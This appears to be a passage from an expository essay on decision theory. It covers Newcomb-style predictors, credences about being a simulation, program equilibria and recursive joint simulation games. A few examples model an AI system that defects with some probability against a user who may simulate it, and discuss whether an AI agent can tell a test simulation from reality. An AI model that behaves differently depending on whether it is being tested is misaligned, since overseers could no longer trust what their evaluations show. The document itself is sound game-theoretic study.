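| **Neither** | Either box, with equal probability | Either box |

The problem can also arise without a predictor. The absent-minded driver has no ratifiable policy if he can't randomise. A driver who expects to continue would rather exit, as before. A driver who expects to exit must be at the first intersection, so he would rather continue once and take the next exit, which leads home. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* notes that this kind of forgetfulness can make randomising necessary for an optimal strategy.

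Being unable to randomise can be a problem for an agent made up of exact copies only when some mixed policy is better than the best deterministic one, as it is for the driver. In Newcomb's problem with one faithful simulation, one-boxing for certain is the best policy, even when mixed policies are included, so it is ratifiable whether or not the agent can randomise.

A causal theorist could drop the ratifiability requirement and ask only that some belief about the agent's own behaviour lead it to the best policy. Cooper and colleagues show that this also fails in the simulated offer, because the argument about the less likely box applies whatever expectation the agent starts from. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that having the buyer follow the plan it would have committed to earlier saves it the $0.20 on Monday but doesn't help with the basic offer, which involves only one decision.

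They also suggest letting the buyer consider several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty on one of these distributions, so he declines both. The drawback is that he can refuse both of two bets even though at least one of them must win, which an ordinary maximiser of expected value facing these prices would never do. In the standard Newcomb's problem, this buyer still takes both boxes. If he also thinks he is as likely to be the predictor's simulation as the real buyer, he takes only one, because one-boxing is then worth at least $500,500 whatever he believes about his counterpart, while two-boxing may be worth only $1,000. The rule also keeps him from buying in the simulated offer, where his worst case is that his counterpart takes the same box as he does. His caution about what his counterpart will do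 protects him from the seller, rather than his beliefs about where he is, which are the same in both problems.

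## When the agent's model of the predictor is wrong

So far the agent has known how its predictor or twin responds to its policy. A real agent might know only the predictor's track record and a rumour about its method, and have to guess the rest. Some wrong guesses don't change the agent's choice, but others make it miss out on nearly everything it could have won.

### What a track record can hide

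Let M be $2,500 and K be $1,000, and suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. One-boxing is the best policy if the accuracy exceeds 1/2 + K/(2M), which is 70% with these prizes. An agent that believes the accuracy is 65% expects $1,625 from one box and $1,875 from both, so it takes both. At the true accuracy, taking both boxes yields $1,625 on average, which is $250 less than one-boxing would.

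An agent loses nothing by misjudging the predictor's accuracy if its estimate and the true accuracy are both above 70% or both below it. An agent that thinks this predictor is right 99% of the time still takes one box. When an error does change the choice, the loss is the difference between (2a − 1)M and K, where a is the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 71%, that is only $50. With the usual prizes the threshold is 50.05%, so an agent is unlikely to choose wrongly unless it thinks the predictor is guessing. But if it thinks that and the true accuracy is 75%, it loses $499,000.

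These figures are for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. Under the coin model, in which the predictor either simulates the agent or guesses, a halver takes one box only if it believes the predictor's accuracy is at least about 79%. If the accuracy is actually 75%, a halver who knows this takes both boxes, while one who overestimates it at 80% takes one box and earns $250 more.

A predictor's overall accuracy can mislead the agent. Neal discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that a predictor can be right about most people without being right about most of those who make each choice. For example, if 95 people in 100 take both boxes and a predictor forecasts that everyone will, it is right 95% of the time but never fills an opaque box. An agent that puts 0.95 into the formula m = 2a − 1 concludes that the predictor simulates it nine times in ten, takes one box and gets nothing. The relevant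 quantity is how much likelier a full box is for one-boxers than for two-boxers. If the predictor is right about a share r₁ of one-boxers and a share r₂ of two-boxers, this difference is r₁ + r₂ − 1, which here is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

A track record can also make a predictor look worse than it is. If a predictor runs one faithful simulation of someone who chooses by tossing a fair coin, the simulation tosses its own coin and makes the same choice only half the time. An agent that knows only this 50% record might conclude that the predictor guesses. It would then take both boxes and, with the usual prizes, win $999,000 less than if it had taken one.

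In one of Neal's examples, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart and predicts each person's more likely choice, so it is right 80% of the time. It always fills the box for people in the first group, whereas a predictor that followed the coin model with 80% accuracy would fill it for them with probability only 0.68. This difference affects which policy is best. Suppose M is $2,500 and the predictor fills the box for everyone who is more likely than not to one-box. An agent can then earn almost $3,000 on average by one-boxing slightly more than half the time, but an agent that assumes the coin model one-boxes every time and earns $2,500.

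### Simulations that affect nothing

Let M be $10,000 and K be $1,000, and suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability 1/2 and otherwise guesses. One-boxing is worth $7,500 ex ante, and two-boxing is worth $3,500. The predictor might also run simulations for other reasons, such as testing its software. Suppose an agent believes that the predictor runs nine extra simulations of this kind whenever it simulates the agent.

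A halver has credence 1/2 that the predictor guessed. The other 1/2 is split equally among the eleven copies that exist if the predictor simulated the agent, so each gets 1/22. Only one of the ten simulations affects the box, so the halver has credence 1/22 that one-boxing gains $10,000. It has credence 1/2 + 1/22 = 12/22 that it is the real agent and that one-boxing loses $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore ($10,000 − $12,000)/22, or about −$91, and the halver takes both boxes. Eight simulations beyond the one that affects the box would have been enough to change its choice.

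For a thirder, idle simulations change the size of the lead but not its sign. Here they raise the expected number of decision points from 1.5 to 6, so the lead falls from $4,000/1.5 to $4,000/6.

| The agent believes there are | Halver's lead for one-boxing | Thirder's lead for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra simulations** | $1,750 | $2,667 |
| **Nine, only when the predictor simulates** | −$91 | $667 |
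| **Nine, even when it guesses** | $359 | $381 |

As the last row shows, a halver also needs to know when the extra simulations run. A mistake about this can cost it $4,000, and it can't use the predictor's track record to correct the mistake, because the extra simulations don't affect any forecast.

### How much one simulation counts

An agent that uses thirding can still do badly if it is wrong about how many simulations the predictor runs and how it combines them. Suppose the predictor runs one faithful simulation, but the agent believes that it runs three and follows the majority. With the usual prizes, an agent that expects to two-box then settles on two-boxing and earns $1,000, as it would against a real majority of three. If it had known that there was only one simulation, it would have calculated that one-boxing was better by $499,500, whatever it expected to do.

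An agent that has the same false belief but expects to one-box does much better. It still takes both boxes about one time in 6,000, which would be slightly profitable if the predictor followed the majority of three simulations. Against a single simulation, this costs the agent about $167 on average.

The opposite error costs the agent little. If it believes there is one simulation when there are three, it one-boxes every time and earns eight cents less than the best policy with the usual prizes, or $35 less if M is $2,500. More generally, if one-boxing more often never makes a full box less likely, an agent that always one-boxes falls short of the best policy by at most K, while one that always two-boxes can fall short by M − K or more. So when M is much larger than K, an agent that is unsure how much its simulated choice counts risks less ex ante by one-boxing.

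An agent may never learn from experience that its model of the predictor is wrong. A predictor that runs one simulation and a predictor that follows the majority of three both leave the box empty for anyone who always two-boxes and fill it for anyone who always one-boxes, so a perfect record with such people is consistent with both methods. The results differ only for people who randomise, except those who one-box exactly half the time, for whom both methods fill the box half the time. If someone one-boxes 10% of the time, the predictor with one simulation fills the box 10% of the time, and the predictor with three fills it 2.8% of the time.

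### Twins with different shoes

In one Prisoner's Dilemma from Cooper and colleagues, the twins wear shoes of different colours. Suppose one twin gains 2 by defecting and 3 if her sister cooperates. Her sister chooses once and cooperates with the same probability p as she does. Her ex ante payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p, so her best policy is to cooperate.

If she sees red shoes and concludes that she is the twin in red, cooperating seems to lose her 2 and gain her nothing, so she defects and gets 2 instead of 3. If she gave credence 1/2 to each of the two decision points, the expected payoff from cooperating would be higher by (1/2) × 3 − (1/2) × 2 = 0.5, and she would cooperate. Here, her correct belief about which twin she is led her to the worse policy.

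Under GGT, the agent's credence does not depend on what a dependant can see. Cooper and colleagues extend GGT to several observations, such as red shoes and blue shoes, by giving the policy a separate part for each. When the agent examines one part, it weights each dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to it. They prove that every ex ante optimal policy is still ratifiable if the dependants respond smoothly to each part.

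It is also a mistake for an agent to identify with someone who merely looks the same. Suppose the other prisoner is a stranger in identical shoes who makes up his own mind. A woman who gave credence 1/2 to being him would cooperate in the hope of influencing a choice that does not depend on hers, and she would lose 2. She needs to know whether the other person's choice varies with her own. Shoes could matter if they affected how the two people choose. For example, if the twins had agreed as children that whoever wears red shoes gives way, the choice of the twin in red would be poor evidence of what the twin in blue does.

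### Samples or the whole policy

In the adversarial offer with four simulations, the predictor puts $3 in a box that none of the four took, but only if all four made the same choice. The best policy buys a box about 4.6% of the time, for an average gain of one cent. When it buys, it chooses one box about 79% of the time and the other about 21%, according to Cooper and colleagues. This makes simulations that all buy more likely to choose the same box, but the policy buys so rarely that the effect adds almost nothing.

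An agent that thinks it may be one of the four simulations is indifferent at this policy. If it is the real agent, buying gains about $0.24. If it is a simulation, buying loses about $0.06, because the other three refuse 87% of the time and it then causes the predictor to withhold $3 that the real agent might have won. There are four simulations for each real agent, so the two effects cancel.

The calculation changes if the agent thinks that, as the predictor's copy, it would be choosing the whole policy that the predictor reads. Suppose it is following the best policy and favours box 1. If it is the copy, it would rather choose box 2, because the predictor would then put $3 in box 1, which the real agent is more likely to buy. If it is the real agent, it would also rather buy box 2, which is very slightly more likely to hold the money. It therefore abandons the best policy, however likely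 it thinks it is to be the copy.

If such an agent gives some credence to being real, it can settle only on a policy that favours neither box. If it buys the two boxes equally often, the copy is indifferent among all three choices. The real agent is indifferent only when each box holds $3 with probability 1/3, which happens when it buys a box about 9.6% of the time. It then pays $1 for an expected $1, so its mistake costs it all of the small profit that was available.

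The reverse mistake is harmless. If the predictor actually read the policy and filled the boxes with the same probabilities as before, an agent that modelled it as running four simulations would still find the best policy ratifiable.

### Genes and statistics

An agent may also be wrong to think that the predictor simulates anyone. Suppose the predictor tests a gene at the agent's birth and, across the population, correctly predicts 75% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers. If this agent is typical, its dependence function is 1/4 + p/2, the same as for a predictor that simulates half the time and otherwise guesses. With M at $2,500, one-boxing is therefore still the ex ante optimal policy.

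A causal theorist can reject the simulation model here because no copy of the agent exists. The agent therefore knows that it is real and that nothing it does can change its genes. A credence of 1/3 in being a simulation is then mistaken, and an agent that acts on it gives up $1,000. Planning ahead does not help unless, as Cooper and colleagues note, the agent imagines choosing before its own birth, when it could intervene on its genes.

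Those who defend the model as a device reply that it only has to give the right dependence function, not describe what the predictor does. They say it succeeds, since people who take one box do leave with more on average. Cooper and colleagues accordingly define dependants as parts of the environment whose policies depend "subjectively" on the agent's. A causal theorist can accept all the figures and still object that the dependence function in this case compares people with different genes, while the agent has only one set. On this view, one-boxing is the same mistake as giving up the harmless habit in the medical case.

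*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) separates the agent's decision theory from other factors that a predictor might use, such as age, sex and education. The decision theory may influence the forecast, for instance if it affects eye movements, body language or neural activity that the predictor measures. The forecast could then remain accurate even if someone intervened to change how the agent makes decisions. If the predictor used only age, sex and education, the same intervention might change the agent's choice but not the forecast.

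How the predictor works matters to defenders of the model too, because a record of predicting other people may not show how the forecast varies with this agent's policy. Neal examines a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show with an oracle who is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so before choosing she can work out that the opaque box is empty. If she modelled the oracle as simulating her with probability 0.98, she would take only the opaque box and leave with nothing. An evidential reasoner who used everything the contestant knows would also take both boxes, so taking only the opaque box is a mistake here whether or not one accepts CDT.

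Neal then changes the story so that the contestant has just begun her studies, after a career in military intelligence, and has not heard what other students think. If she considers herself a typical student, her choice is evidence of what the others do, and so of what the oracle predicted. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, the 99% figure may not apply to her, since the oracle could achieve it without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers. Neal adds that it is harder to believe oneself an exception when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time than when it is right 90% of the time.

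An agent may not know how the predictor works. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* holds that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, while Neal accepts this only for nearly perfect predictors. An undecided causal theorist can treat whether the predictor uses simulation as another chance event. Let s be the probability, before the agent considers whether it is in a simulation, that a 75% predictor owes its accuracy to simulation. On the coin model, the predictor then simulates the agent s/2 times on average, so a thirder takes one box if sM/2 exceeds K. With M at $2,500, s must be above 80%. With M at $1,000,000, s need only be above 0.2%, so even a causal theorist who strongly suspects that the predictor uses genes or statistics should usually take one box.

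### What the agent has to know

An agent that uses the model as a device needs the dependence function F. If F is a straight line, the agent needs to know only whether the probability of a full box is more than K/M higher when it is certain to one-box than when it is certain to two-box, so a rough estimate is often enough. If F is curved, the agent can check ratifiability from the value and slope of F at the expected policy, but it needs the rest of the curve to tell whether another policy would be better. It must also know whether its copies randomise independently, which F does not specify.

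A thirder with the correct F can ignore the number of simulations, but a halver can't. A causal theorist who treats the credences as literal beliefs also needs to know whether the predictor runs any simulations, and may refuse to use the model even when F is correct.

F must also be the right function for this agent, given everything the agent knows about itself. The agent can use other people's results to estimate F only if it resembles them in whatever the predictor responds to. If none of those people randomised, their results give only the two ends of the curve, where the agent is certain to choose one option or the other.

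## Agents and predictors that simulate each other

So far, the predictor could study the agent, but the agent couldn't study the predictor. When each can simulate the other, the obvious strategy of working out the other's move and then responding to it may never produce a move.

Game theorists study mutual simulation in program games, where each player submits a computer program that acts for them and can read the other program's source code before choosing. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either defects, adding $1 to their own earnings, or cooperates, adding $3 to the other player's. Two cooperators earn $3 each, two defectors earn $1 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator earns $4.

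The earliest papers on such games proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns $3, and a player who switches to anything else earns at most $1. But if one programmer types an extra space, the programs no longer match and both defect. A program that responds to its opponent's behavior rather than its opponent's code would be less fragile. The simplest such program runs the opponent and copies its move. If both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither computation ends.

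### Stopping the regress

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) stops the regress with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, some run in the chain of simulations eventually cooperates outright, and each run above it copies that cooperation. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1.

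Neither player can gain by submitting something else. Let c be the probability that an opponent cooperates against Oesterheld's program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the opponent earns on average

(1 − c) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)c] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below 2/3. At ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects earns $1.15 and one that always cooperates earns $3.

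A chain that starts with a real program has exactly k runs with probability ε(1 − ε)^(k−1), so its average length is 1/ε, or 20 runs at ε = 0.05. Each of the two real programs starts a chain, and the two programs alternate within each chain. Each program therefore runs 20 times on average across both chains but only once for real, so a thirder has credence 1/20 that a given run is the real one.

A causal reasoner in the chain needs more than that credence to decide what to do, because a simulated run can affect either player's real move. About 51% of a program's runs are in the chain its own real run started. If one of these defected, every run above it would copy it and the program's own player would defect, which gains that player $1. The other 49% are in the opponent's chain, where defecting would make the opponent defect, which costs the program's own player $3. Cooperating is therefore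 better by about 0.49 × $3 − 0.51 × $1, or 95 cents.

The runs must draw their random numbers separately. If they shared them, a program that once decided to simulate would do so forever. Even with separate draws, the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long running times as a drawback. At ε = 0.05, about one chain in twenty has more than 58 runs. Raising ε shortens the chains but loses more to opponents that always defect.

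Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The run that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round, and each run above it corresponds to a later one. He extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for the one-shot game. He calls the result robust because it does not depend on the opponent's exact code, but he tells Filan that this notion of robustness is intuitive and that nobody has formalized it as a solution concept.

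### Three or more players

The method fails with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow, and the computation ends with probability only ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but if it saw that opponent defect, it could not tell whether the opponent was exploiting the others or punishing a third player for defecting.

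*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs access to one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program on copies of the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulated programs have lower counts, so the nesting can go no deeper than the original count. The programs can also check the whole history of simulated moves to see which one defected first.

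With the shared sequence, programs of this kind can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve everything that programs comparing each other's code can. The shared numbers help here because the programs use them to coordinate the depth of the simulations, whereas in the adversarial offer, copies that shared their random choices left a causal reasoner with no ratifiable policy.

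### Paying to simulate

The regress does not arise if only one player can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who has $100,000 and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects to lose her money, so she declines and neither side earns anything.

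Bobble then shares part of the system's source code, which lets Alice pay $7,000 to simulate the system and see what it will do. She cannot rely on this to produce cooperation every time. If she were sure the system would cooperate, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then want it to defect. In the new equilibrium, the system defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6. Each side is indifferent between its two options:

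| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| **Alice simulates** | 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 |
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 |
| **Bobble's system cooperates** | $25,000 |
| **Bobble's system defects** | 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 |

If simulating cost only $1,000, the system would defect 1% of the time. Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent. Walking away also remains an equilibrium for Alice, so simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

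Kovařík and his co-authors prove a general version for games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle, where both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. Apart from some cases with tied payoffs, simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if it lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, but one of them would keep her share in a password-protected account. If her partner could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, so she refuses to join him and neither makes a profit.

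These results assume that the AI system either cannot tell whether it is in a simulation or cannot react to the difference, and that the simulation reveals the exact action the system will take, including the result of any random choice. Bobble also fixes the system's instructions in advance, which matters a great deal for causal reasoning. If the system instead chose afresh each time on Bobble's behalf, expecting to cooperate at any other decision point, defecting would look better by about $57,000 in expectation under thirding. The system would have credence 5/11 that it is Alice's simulation, where defecting would cost Bobble $25,000, and 6/11 that it is real, where defecting would gain Bobble $125,000. Bobble can make the simulated and real choices match by writing the instructions, but a causal reasoner inside the system controls only one of them.

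A later paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption about random choices. Alice can learn only the probabilities with which Bob's robot will act. Cooperation now earns each of them $20,000, and defection moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob. If Bob's robot cooperated every time, he could lower its rate to 99% and Alice would still trust it after simulating. For the same reason, he could keep lowering the rate to about 83.5%, just above the point at which trusting is no better for Alice than walking away. At that rate she cannot recover a simulation fee of $2,000, so she does not simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

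Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially, for a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. Bob then has a reason not to go below about 88%, because Alice would switch from full to partial trust and he would earn less. The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule, whereas Alice has her own payoffs and simulates only when it is worth the fee. How well she can predict therefore helps determine whether she predicts at all.

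### Simulations within simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes players who jointly watch a simulation of their interaction before they act. A single simulation does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because players who have just watched one know they are real and so have no reason to cooperate.

The paper therefore lets the simulated players watch a simulation too, and the players in that one as well. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't start another simulation. The players at the deepest level then act without having watched anything, the players one level up see the result and act, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs, and all the players, simulated or real, care only about those payoffs.

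Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect in a simulation below them. A player who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, since that is the chance that there is no level above. With the payoffs from the earlier game, a real player gains $1 by defecting. If the player is simulated, everyone above will defect too, and the player's real counterpart will earn $1 instead of $3. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97.

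The main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game with discounted payoffs. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. With a 1% chance of refusal, the real move takes place at the k-th level from the bottom with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(k−1), which is exactly the weight of the k-th round in a repeated game whose payoffs shrink by 1% a round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the threat of punishment can also enforce unfair arrangements, such as one where a player must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. People will probably use the device only if everyone gains, because it requires each player's consent.

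The dispute between halvers and thirders nearly disappears here once the players learn how many levels are below them. Before that, a thirder has credence 1% in being real and a halver about 4.7%. But the players choose only after seeing the number, and no two levels have the same number below them. At that point, thirders and double halvers agree on 1%. Lewisian halvers still disagree because they favour possible worlds with fewer copies. If they see no simulations below them, their credence in being real is about 21%.

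Unlike the twins in the earlier cases, the other player here may observe the agent's choice in a simulation and respond to it. That response would be an ordinary causal effect of the choice, so cooperation does not depend on a controversial theory of choice either.

Cooperation depends on the players never being sure that they are real. Suppose the device can run at most 100 simulations. A player who sees 100 must be real and defects. A player who sees 99 knows that anyone above will defect regardless, and so defects too. The same reasoning continues down to the deepest level. Cooperation unravels in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, though some other games allow better outcomes even with a fixed limit.

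Kovarik and colleagues answer two objections to the assumption that players cannot distinguish simulation from reality. The first is that a conscious being can always tell that it is real. They reply that an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which can in principle be the same in both cases. They take more seriously the practical objection that a convincing simulation may be hard to build. If Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount between $0 and $100,000, the input need not reveal which run is real. If the programs instead made the payments through online banking, the third party would have to build a convincing copy of the banks' systems.

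### An agent that can work out the prediction

A predictor may also be too weak to simulate the agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor forecasts from a general understanding of how the agent reasons, while the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation. The agent can therefore learn the forecast before it chooses.

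Once an agent has calculated the predictor's forecast, it gives that forecast probability 1, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. An evidential reasoner agrees, because evidence from its own choice cannot change a probability of 1. The predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent calculates that the box is empty, takes both boxes and earns $1,000. An evidential reasoner too weak to run the calculation would have taken only the opaque box, which an accurate predictor would have filled, and so would have earned $999,000 more.

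This problem is harder than the one with transparent boxes, which an updateless agent can handle by choosing its policy before it looks. Here the agent has calculated the forecast, so it has no observation to set aside. If it relies on the result while comparing policies, the forecast will seem the same under all of them. Nor can the agent outwit an accurate predictor by doing the opposite of whatever it calculates, because no forecast about such an agent could be right.

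The usual defence of two-boxing, that the million was never on offer, is no weaker here. A causal reasoner already certain it was real would have taken both boxes without the calculation, so the extra power does not harm that reasoner. The extra power harms only agents that would otherwise have taken one box, including causal reasoners who thought they might be simulations.

Some causal reasoners one-box because they are unsure whether they are real or simulated. They lose this reason if they run the predictor themselves. A full simulation of such an agent would have to include the agent's own run of the predictor, and the predictor lacks the computing resources for that. An agent that knows this and has finished running the predictor can conclude that it is real.

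An agent that can simulate the predictor may be better off choosing before it starts. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for a limited number of steps and leaves the box empty if the agent has not one-boxed by then. Until then, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation, so the original simulation argument applies. At equal credences, taking one box at once is worth $499,500 more than continuing to calculate and then taking both. Like Elga's Professor Evidentia, who covered her ears, this agent has a motive to stay ignorant, but its motive is causal, because continuing to calculate would leave the real box empty if the agent is the simulation.

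This solution requires a predictor that runs the agent's first steps. If the predictor uses only general reasoning about agents of this type, no copy of the agent ever exists. A causal reasoner could still assign some credence to being the predictor, as a device, as in GGT, and take one box. But it would have to keep that credence even after proving that it was the real agent, and disregard a forecast it had derived itself.
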